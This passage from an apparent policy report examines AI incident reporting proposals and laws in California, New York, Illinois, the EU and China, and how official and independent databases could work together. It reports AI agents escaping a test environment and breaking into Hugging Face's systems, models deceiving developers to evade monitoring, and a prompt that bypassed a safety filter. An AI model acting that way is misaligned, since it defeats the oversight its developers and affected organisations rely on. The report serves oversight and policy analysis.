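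The hub would require as little information as possible and let reporters hide their identity from everyone but its staff. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the data if they let the hub share a redacted version of their own reports. Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. They compare this with the $73.9 million in 2024 funding for a mandatory programme for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

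The plan is weakest on what happens to a report after it arrives. Staff could share credible threats with the leaders of other departments, and might pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues say only that the government should take steps to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily. A company's lawyers would want a firmer promise. The aviation system that inspired the hub, for example, restricts how the regulator can use a pilot's report.

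The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has also proposed that NIST host national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It argues that private efforts lack the resources to do this. In ARI's version, NIST's own researchers could also analyse the reports and use them to write standards.

Caroline Jeanmarie set out the Future Society's more recent call for a federal AI incident database in a Bloomberg Government article of 23 December 2025. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The clinic would not have to report its patient's case, because the patient survived.

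The Future Society's later report recommends national databases too, but it also suggests adding standard AI codes to the forms that regulators already use. This would be closer to a federated system and probably cheaper. The clinic would tick a box on its usual medication-error form and name the software, but staff who did not know that AI was involved would leave the box empty.

Congress considered two approaches in June 2026. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would run a voluntary programme and create or adapt a national database of AI flaws. Its definition of a flaw does not require anyone to have been harmed. For incidents, NIST would only convene experts and agencies to consider a voluntary process and assess whether it would be worth the cost. The database could therefore list a flaw, such as the model's tendency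 to drop "not", before anyone had decided whether to collect reports of incidents like the patient's.

The other bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make some reporting compulsory. According to PYMNTS, companies would have to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, within seven days of discovering them. NIST belongs to that department, so the two bills together would give the department both a voluntary and a mandatory reporting system. Companies might find it hard to confide in one part of the department while another part polices them.

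### Ortega's national security regime

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a much more powerful recipient for reports of a much narrower set of events. Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people within months, such as a cyberattack on the electricity grid, help with making a biological weapon, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

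Before releasing a frontier system to the public, the developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system does not pose such a threat. For example, the developer might argue that the system cannot help cybersecurity novices find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be an experiment in which novices did no better with the system than without it.

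A reportable incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". Ortega prefers this to the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, because staff may not know what is plausible during an emergency. If they have already written down what their system cannot do, they only have to notice that someone is using it to do one of those things.

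The regime would work as follows:

- The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, describing what happened, its effects and any response so far.
- The agency coordinates emergency measures if they are needed, such as warning power companies.
- Once the danger has passed, the agency can investigate. It can demand documents, records of what users typed, and some access to the model's internal workings.
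- It can then order changes to safety procedures at every relevant developer, including those that had no incident.

In Ortega's worked example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The attack weakens the developer's argument that people could not bypass the model's safeguards, and the developer calls the agency six hours after discovering the attack. The agency warns the grid and gives the attacker's details to the police. An investigation that begins 20 days after the report finds that a new kind of prompt bypassed the model's safety filter. The agency then requires developers to test for similar prompts before they release a model.

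Applying orders to the whole industry has an advantage that Ortega does not mention. If a company reported an incident, its competitors would also have to pay for the resulting changes, so reporting would put the company at less of a disadvantage.

The definition of an incident has two problems, though. A developer could avoid reports by claiming very little. Ortega recognises this and suggests that the agency check each case before release, to make sure it includes broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". A developer that claims its safeguards are robust could instead generate too many reports, because people constantly try to get round the safeguards of popular models and each success could count as an incident. Ortega leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be, and whether a government agency would have the skills to investigate.

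The regime is modelled on the laws for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, which also require rapid notice and cover events that harmed nobody. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear plant reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. These precedents show that the powers are workable, but not that they would suit software with millions of users.

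The regime also wouldn't cover the missing "not", because it has nothing to do with national security. A government that adopted the regime would still need another way to learn about the bank, the clinic and the school.

The proposals and precedents give the recipient very different powers:

| Recipient | Must companies report? | Can it demand evidence? | Can it order changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
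| NTSB | Yes, for significant accidents | Yes | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Yes, for certain crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Hub proposed by Croxton and colleagues | No | It can follow up, but the proposal gives it no power to compel answers | No |
| Ortega's agency | Yes, within 24 hours | Yes | Yes |

### Arguments against centralisation

If a central body replaced other regulators, it could lose their sector expertise, which is a serious objection. The objection is weak if the body only compares reports, because it could ask the health regulator what a medication error means and still notice that the same model was involved in a bad loan. It would also need different procedures for different kinds of incident. McGregor warns that security specialists and people who work on general safety have different priorities and methods, and that forcing either group to use the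 other's rules slows adoption.

A single leak from a central database could expose many companies' most dangerous findings, but splitting the data among several agencies would not necessarily make it safer. If each agency had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, one central store would have a 2% chance of losing everything. Ten separate stores would have an 18% chance of at least one leak, but each leak would expose only a tenth of the data. The expected loss is the same, so splitting the data mainly prevents the worst case. It could even increase the expected loss if small agencies have weaker security, or if every agency receives copies of the others' files. A better precaution is to share only basic fields, such as the model, the date and the type of harm, and leave the technical details with whoever needs them.

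Political influence is harder to guard against. A government that wants to promote its AI industry, or that uses a faulty model itself, may not want to publish embarrassing reports. With only one official collection, outsiders may have no other figures to check it against. Companies can apply pressure too. McGregor points out that the Consumer Product Safety Commission struggled to win its power to collect and distribute data on product hazards, and that opponents still contest that power.

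Setting up the system by statute would help because officials could not quietly close it, though Congress could still cut its budget. The two bills of June 2026 contain other possible safeguards. The flaw-reporting bill would allow a university or research institution to maintain the database instead of NIST. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, so someone outside the administration would know that a report existed.

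## What have laws required so far, and did they cover the first serious cases?

By December 2026, the European Union, China and three American states had passed laws that require some companies to report some AI incidents. California's, the first of the American laws, had been in force for less than a year. Its hardest case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California officials said the incident fell below the law's threshold for reporting.

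### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A hospital that uses such a model, or a small firm that builds a product on one, has no duty to report under it.

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

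- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

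A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

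Only the fourth kind of incident can be a near miss, since the other three require harm. The definition also excludes most ordinary injuries. When the prescribing assistant's misplaced decimal point put a patient in intensive care, the developer would probably not have had to report it, because nobody had lost control of the model in the usual sense.

The enacted text requires developers to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. A California State Assembly committee analysis instead describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident.

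If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. On a literal reading, however, loss of control is a critical safety incident only once it has caused an injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and got into a hospital's network but had not yet hurt anyone, the 24-hour rule would not apply unless the model had also deceived its developer, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

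A report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to name the model or give the cause. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to, so the law allows phased reporting without requiring developers to complete it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises state laws for requiring reports without settling what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep. An official who received a report of a serious incident might find that the relevant logs no longer existed.

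SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. The California Legislature justified this by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but even these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Nothing in the law stops an injured person's lawyers from using a report in court, so the confidentiality protects a company's reputation but does not address the fear of lawsuits, which McGregor thinks is the main obstacle to sharing.

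The law partly separates receiving reports from punishing companies. Cal OES collects the reports, but only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty in court, of up to $1 million per violation. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, face this penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

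For a large developer, the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the state discovered one in five unreported incidents, the developer would pay on average at most $200,000 in fines for each incident it didn't report. A lawsuit over a serious injury could easily cost more.

SB 53 also gives the state some information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Employees who manage such risks can report to the attorney general or a federal authority before anyone is hurt, if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting.

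### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. It originally differed markedly from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the act's definitions, which include SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and its requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury.

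New York's law differs from California's mainly in speed, requiring a report within 72 hours. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). As in California, the reports are exempt from the public records law. On 10 November 2026 the state opened a portal where large developers must register before the law takes effect.

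Illinois's SB 315 also starts on 1 January 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* identifies it as the first state law to require third-party audits, which begin in 2028. Auditors will check whether a large developer has followed its published safety framework and issued the required reports on its models. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an audit may not reveal an incident that the company kept to itself. An auditor might still notice that the company was not looking for incidents.

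In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws. He favours starting with required disclosure, arguing that prescriptive rules cannot keep pace with AI. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks and holding them to those frameworks. It is less convincing for incident reporting, because the definition of a reportable incident is itself a prescriptive rule and can go out of date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law provides for no such review of "critical safety incident".

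### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, education and credit decisions, and in the safety components of many regulated products. Under Article 73, the company that provides such a system must report a "serious incident" to the national authority that supervises the market where it happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

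- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single injury is enough to trigger this duty, so it could cover the patient in intensive care. It can also cover discrimination, which the three American laws leave out, but it does not cover near misses. The organisation using the system, in this case the hospital, would also have to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. But if the prescribing assistant counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the injury has to be reported through the existing system for devices.

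The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore almost no record by which to judge this duty.

The other duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carry this risk. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, part of the Commission, without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies that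 have not signed, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other adequate means.

The code comes closest to the phased reporting that Wei and Heim favour. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any corrective measures. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in them.

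Companies have had to comply with this second duty since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### China

China has no close equivalent of SB 53. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, focus on content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. A provider that finds people using its service for illegal activities must act against them and report them.

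China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, cover serious technical failures and attacks. They apply to anyone who operates a network in China, whether or not AI is involved. For incidents above a certain severity, most private operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the body that oversees them. Direct losses of 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) are enough to put an incident in this category. That is less than a thousandth of California's threshold for property damage. Operators that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly can receive lighter penalties or none.

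These rules require fast reporting and apply broadly, but they suit attacks on networks better than faults in models. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company, the company would have to report the attack on its network, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything unless its own systems were also affected.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum fine | Applies from |
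|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million, large developers only | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | State AI office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Similar to California's | January 2027 |
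| EU, high-risk systems | Providers, with some duties for users | National market authorities | 2 to 15 days | Mostly up to member states | Originally August 2026, with delays since |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Providers | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Network operators | Internet regulator, or the responsible authority and police | 1 or 4 hours in most cases | Depends on other laws | November 2025 |

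All three American states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Borrowed channels in other countries

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined what 20 of them, including the EU, had done by 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions found were in binding law.

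The study distinguishes reporting channels built for general-purpose AI from those that governments have borrowed from older rules. It finds that most reporting duties use borrowed channels, and that four in five of the bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI have mandates older than the technology. The duties therefore fall on companies that these bodies already regulated for other reasons, such as banks and online platforms, and seldom on the company that built the model.

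In the case of the model that dropped the word "not", the bank and the clinic might each have to report to their own supervisor. The model's developer, probably in another country, would have no duty to tell anyone that the bank, the clinic and the school all used the same model.

Borrowed channels have the advantage that they already exist, companies know how to use them, and the officials who run them understand the sector. They could become the basis of a federated system if governments added a field for the model's name. But a government that relies on them will learn about general-purpose AI mainly through its effects on industries the government already supervises.

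Schwab and colleagues also draw on Gomez and others' comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules, which identified three gaps. Neither regime has a way to combine related incidents that are each below the threshold, a duty to report near misses, or a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Schwab's group found the same gaps in the countries they studied.

The first gap already matters in practice. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Each event might be too minor to report alone, but an official who received all 19 would have good reason to ask whether the same weakness had caused several of them.

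### Washington

The United States has no comparable federal duty. A rewritten version of H.R. 9333, the bill for a voluntary database of AI flaws at NIST, was before the House Science Committee in June 2026, and the bill does not appear to have become law since.

Federal rules could one day replace some of the states' requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states would let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. California requires the federal rule to be at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule but fails to do so breaks state law.

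H.R. 9333 could hardly qualify, because a voluntary flaw database is not equivalent to a duty to report incidents. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the other federal bill from June, is a better candidate. Its seven-day deadline for certain dangerous incidents is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If it passed, developers might be able to use the federal system for California but still have to report separately to New York and Illinois.

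### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. This was one of several cases that summer in which agents from OpenAI or Anthropic got onto the open internet and attacked other organisations. No physical injuries were reported.

The state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition makes it fairly easy to see how officials could reach that conclusion:

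| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the behaviour fit? | Did the consequences fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | Unclear | No, there was no known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | No, it was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Yes, on any ordinary reading | No, there was no known death or injury |
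| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Arguable | No harm is required, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

In two of the four rows, the agents behaved much as the legislators had feared, and the incident fell outside the law only because the damage was too small.

The best argument for a report is in the fourth row, and it depends on three points. First, the agents must have used deception against OpenAI. Leaving a test environment defeats a control, but an agent can do that without misleading anyone, for example if the exit was not secured. The argument would be much stronger if the agents hid their activity from the people monitoring them.

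Second, the exception for tests designed to bring out this behaviour looks too narrow to cover everything that happens during a security test. A test of hacking skill requires a model to attack targets, but it is not designed to see whether the model will deceive its own developer. A company's lawyers would probably argue that the exception covers the whole test.

Third, the behaviour has to show a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes. Agents that attack a real company without permission seem to be some evidence of that. But the law does not specify how much evidence is enough, and a developer could point out that breaking into a model-sharing platform falls far short of causing 50 deaths.

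The developer usually makes these judgements first. Officials could consider this incident because it had become public. If a company privately decides that an incident does not qualify, it files no report, and officials may have no chance to disagree.

New York's law would have made no obvious difference, because its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the same thresholds. The EU's code is more promising, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that the European duty did not apply yet.

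| Event | The three American laws | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist catches a tenfold dose | No report | No report | No report |
| A tenfold dose puts a patient in intensive care | Probably no report | Report, possibly under the medical device rules | Possibly a report |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No report, on California's interpretation | No report | Probably a report if the law already covered the model |

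Many of the earlier proposals would have covered the break-in. It was undesired behaviour that could cause harm, which fits the definition by Brundage and colleagues. It was also the sort of worrying test result that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to share. It would have been reportable under Ortega's regime if OpenAI had claimed in advance that it could contain its agents during testing.

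Even California's earlier bill might have covered it. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. One example was a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have accepted the original. SB 1047 also contained audits, a shutdown requirement and clearer legal liability, which attracted much of the opposition, so the later bill's narrower definition of an incident may have resulted from that wider dispute.

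### California's response

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI has something to gain from a wider duty, because its competitors would also have to disclose similar incidents. The request still suggests that the biggest developers may not resist a lower threshold as strongly as they resisted SB 1047.

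Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what companies must report. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out that he was seeking advice on measures from the bill he had vetoed, such as a way to shut down dangerous models.

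Before the agencies finished, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law as a way for government to gather evidence on risks that companies understand better than officials do. It recommends that California ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government", and it lists how officials should triage that information as one of the important early choices. Its writers included Kevin Wei, whose framework with Heim sets out the seven design choices, and Michael Chen, who has since joined Cal OES, the agency that will have to do the triage.

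The state's recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them:

- wider reporting of safety incidents
- baseline safety standards, set by the state, for all AI companies
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- verified plans for containing and shutting down models, with a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
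- a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The announcement does not define the additional incidents. If the bills removed the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control, the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. An agent briefly running a harmless command outside its test environment might also qualify, depending on how "loss of control" was interpreted. Legislators would have to choose a threshold between the two, perhaps by counting any case in which an agent accesses an outside organisation's systems without permission.

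The proposed shutdown power could make reports more useful, since officials could act when they learned of a runaway model. It could also make companies more reluctant to report, because admitting a loss of control might lead the state to shut down a profitable product. According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use the power when a company refused to contain its system. A company that reported quickly and contained the system itself would then have much less to fear, especially if the bills made this explicit.

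None of the recommendations is law yet, so SB 53's original definition still applies. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. On 1 December Newsom said he would soon sign another order so that agencies could enforce the new rules as soon as they passed. He expected Becerra, rather than himself, to call the special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026).

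### How many reports have there been?

California does not appear to have published any figures on the reports it has received. The page for the state's reporting portal, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites confidential submissions from developers and the public but gives no count. The EU does not seem to have published a count of reports on general-purpose models either, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

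Without such figures, nobody outside government can tell whether companies are obeying the law. If Cal OES received no reports in 2026, there may have been no critical safety incidents, or developers may have interpreted the definition narrowly or hidden incidents that clearly qualified. The first explanation calls for no response, the second calls for a better definition, and the third calls for investigators and larger fines. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials warned anyone, asked for more evidence or changed a rule because of a report.

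From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may leave out a lot. The agency must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a patient's or researcher's report could go unread and uncounted. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials may also keep the descriptions vague so that readers cannot guess which company was involved.

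The number of critical safety incidents will probably be small because the threshold is so high. The agency could make its report more informative by also counting the submissions it judged not to qualify and giving the reason for each. Legislators could then see how often the definition excluded cases like the Hugging Face break-in, and which parts of its wording excluded them.

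## How would official systems and independent databases work together?

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports that the public cannot read, while the AI Incident Database publishes its findings but cannot require companies to answer questions. A government that sets up an official system could let it replace independent databases, exchange data with them, or use them to check whether companies report what they should. The last two options are compatible, but replacing the databases would rule out both.

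### Replacing the independent databases

A single official record would save work, because two teams would no longer have to write up the same incident. The agency's version would also usually be more accurate. After an overdose involving an AI prescribing assistant, for example, an agency that can demand the assistant's logs would learn little more from a newspaper article.

If official files were the only record of AI incidents, the greatest loss would be events outside the legal definition. The files might contain nothing about the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because California officials considered it below the law's threshold. An independent database can record such an event from press coverage, whatever officials decide. It can also cover discrimination, which the three American state laws leave out, and harm that a government itself caused, as in the Dutch childcare benefits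 scandal.

Companies can sometimes keep a harm from the public even after someone sues. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used broad protective orders and confidential settlements to avoid disclosing product defects. If an editor records the lawsuit when it is filed, the allegation stays public after the parties settle, although readers may never learn whether it was true.

| | Official system | Independent database |
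|---|---|---|
| Sources | Company reports and, if the law allows, logs, test results and usage figures | News articles, court filings, public statements and submissions |
| Publication | Confidentiality rules may limit it to summaries | Free to publish, within the ordinary limits of the law |
| Harms covered | Those in the legal definition | Those in the editors' definition |
| Events that a company or government would rather hide | Depends on companies obeying the law and officials pursuing them | Possible once someone has made the event public |
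| Main weakness | Outsiders cannot easily check it | Editors often cannot find out the cause |

### From a confidential report to a public entry

To exchange data, the two sides need to be able to tell when they are describing the same event. In the hospital case, the exchange could work like this:

1. The hospital reports the tenfold dose. The agency gives the report a number and identifies the assistant and its version from a shared list, so that two spellings of the name do not look like two products.
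2. The agency removes the names of the patient and staff, along with any trade secrets.
3. It publishes a short warning at once. When the investigation ends, it publishes a fuller record under the same number.
4. The independent database imports the public record. If its editors already have an entry on the overdose, they attach the official record to it instead of creating a second incident.
5. The database sends the agency a list of grave incidents for which it has found no official record, and the agency asks the companies about them.

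Independent databases are not ready to work with official systems because they still lack a common set of fields. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) suggests a shared format and standard procedures for anonymising reports before sharing them.

Removing names may not be enough to hide a patient's identity. If a record says that a woman of 71 in a small town received ten times her dose of a heart drug on 3 March, her neighbours will know who she is. The agency could publish only the month, the region and the type of drug, but then the database's editors might not recognise the case. It would be safer for the agency to compare the public entries with its confidential files itself and tell the editors only which entries match. Outsiders would have to trust its work, so an independent auditor should check a sample.

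Matching by date is also difficult because the press often reports incidents late. Abraham and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to the reporting delays for autonomous vehicles. Its median is about 17 days, far below the 170-day average, because some reports came very late. If a program compared each official report only with articles from the next 30 days, it would miss about 40% of the true matches under this distribution. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, so a short window would miss fewer matches. A long window may wrongly join two separate overdoses that involved the same product.

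### What a match rate can show

Suppose independent databases contain 100 grave AI incidents from one year, and the agency finds official reports for 60 of them. It would be easy to conclude that companies obey the law 60% of the time. But there are several possible explanations for the other 40:

- The law did not cover the incident, perhaps because it harmed people's rights and the law deals only with physical harm.
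- The law covered it, but the company did not report it.
- The company did report it, but one of the records had the wrong date or product, so nobody noticed the match.
- The press account was wrong, and either AI was not involved or the harm was not grave.

Two countries with the same match rate could therefore have very different levels of compliance:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to an official report | 60 | 60 |
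| Outside the law | 28 | 4 |
| Reported, but the match was missed | 6 | 2 |
| Press account wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Covered by the law but not reported | 2 | 32 |
| Share of covered incidents that companies reported | 66 of 68 (97%) | 62 of 94 (66%) |

The only way to tell these countries apart is to investigate each of the 40 cases. The agency could ask each company for an explanation and publish the totals without revealing anything confidential.

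Even the 97% figure may be too high. A company has good reason to report an incident that is already in the newspapers, since officials will hear about it anyway. Suppose Country A also had 200 incidents that the law covered but that never became public, and companies reported 40 of them. Companies would then have reported 106 of 268 incidents, or 40%.

Statisticians sometimes use two overlapping lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those on neither list. They multiply the lengths of the lists and divide by the number of cases on both. In Country A, the official list has 106 incidents, the public list has 68 that the law covers, and 66 are on both. The estimate is 106 × 68 ÷ 66, or about 109 incidents, but the true number is 268. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other, and here publicity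 makes a company much more likely to report.

Exchanging data can also distort the match rate. If the database imported the 40 official reports on incidents that the press had missed, all of them would match, and the rate would rise from 60% to 71% without any change in how companies behaved. A fair check would exclude the imported reports.

Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly totals with those from California's collision reports. They did not match individual crashes, so the comparison cannot show whether any company failed to report one. It does suggest that a database can miss changes that appear in an official record. A program that looks for lasting shifts in monthly figures found five in the state's record, and only two of these also appeared in the database's figures.

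The researchers learned more by reading the entries, which let them identify Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023. They deliberately left out the companies' own safety reports, but they presumably knew the industry's history already, so this was not a blind test. Still, a database seems more useful for raising questions about particular events than for checking an official total.

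### Dams, pesticides and nuclear plants

The American dam industry has long relied on an independent body with public support. Stanford University's dam programme began in 1994 with money and practical help from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In an article from about 1998 in Water Power Magazine, the programme said the industry responded coolly at first. Nobody had the authority to make dam owners or regulators take part, so the programme's staff had to win over professional bodies and government agencies. Within four years, many states and federal agencies were reporting incidents regularly.

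To make reporting easier, the programme let engineers send copies of the photographs, drawings and inspection reports they already had. Its staff thought special forms added work and often led to incomplete records. Engineers also decided whether and when to send anything, so they could delay or withhold material if, for instance, the owner was facing a lawsuit.

The programme has lasted, and FEMA's *Dam Safety Tools* lists it among the agency's resources. *Learning from Experience* (McCann and Patel, 2024) describes how it could record the conditions that contributed to an incident as well as the events. The paper's example is Spencer Dam in Nebraska, which failed in March 2019 after ice blocked part of the spillway and water flowed over the embankment. A similar record of the hospital case would include the ward's decision to stop double-checking the assistant's drafts.

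Voluntary reporting of dam incidents has not produced a complete record. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials has collected incidents from state programmes since 2010, but its page *Search the Dam Incident Database* cautions that the collection is not comprehensive. *Dam Safety Incident Reporting and Tracking* (Gee, Young and colleagues, 2024) says that people have historically reported only major failures and near failures. An AI incident database that relied on voluntary reports would probably miss more, because dams are large, stay in one place and appear in a national inventory.

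Pesticide reporting is a better model for connecting official systems with one another. Wei and Heim describe systems at five levels, with local, state and national bodies passing information upwards. Lower levels can deal with local problems themselves and send on only what others could learn from.

This filtering protects national officials from overload, but it can hide a widespread fault that looks minor in each place. If three levels each passed on 30% of the reports about such a fault, only 2.7% would reach the top (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The model that dropped the word "not" could go unnoticed this way. Local offices could prevent this with little extra work by also sending up a monthly count of all incidents for each product and version.

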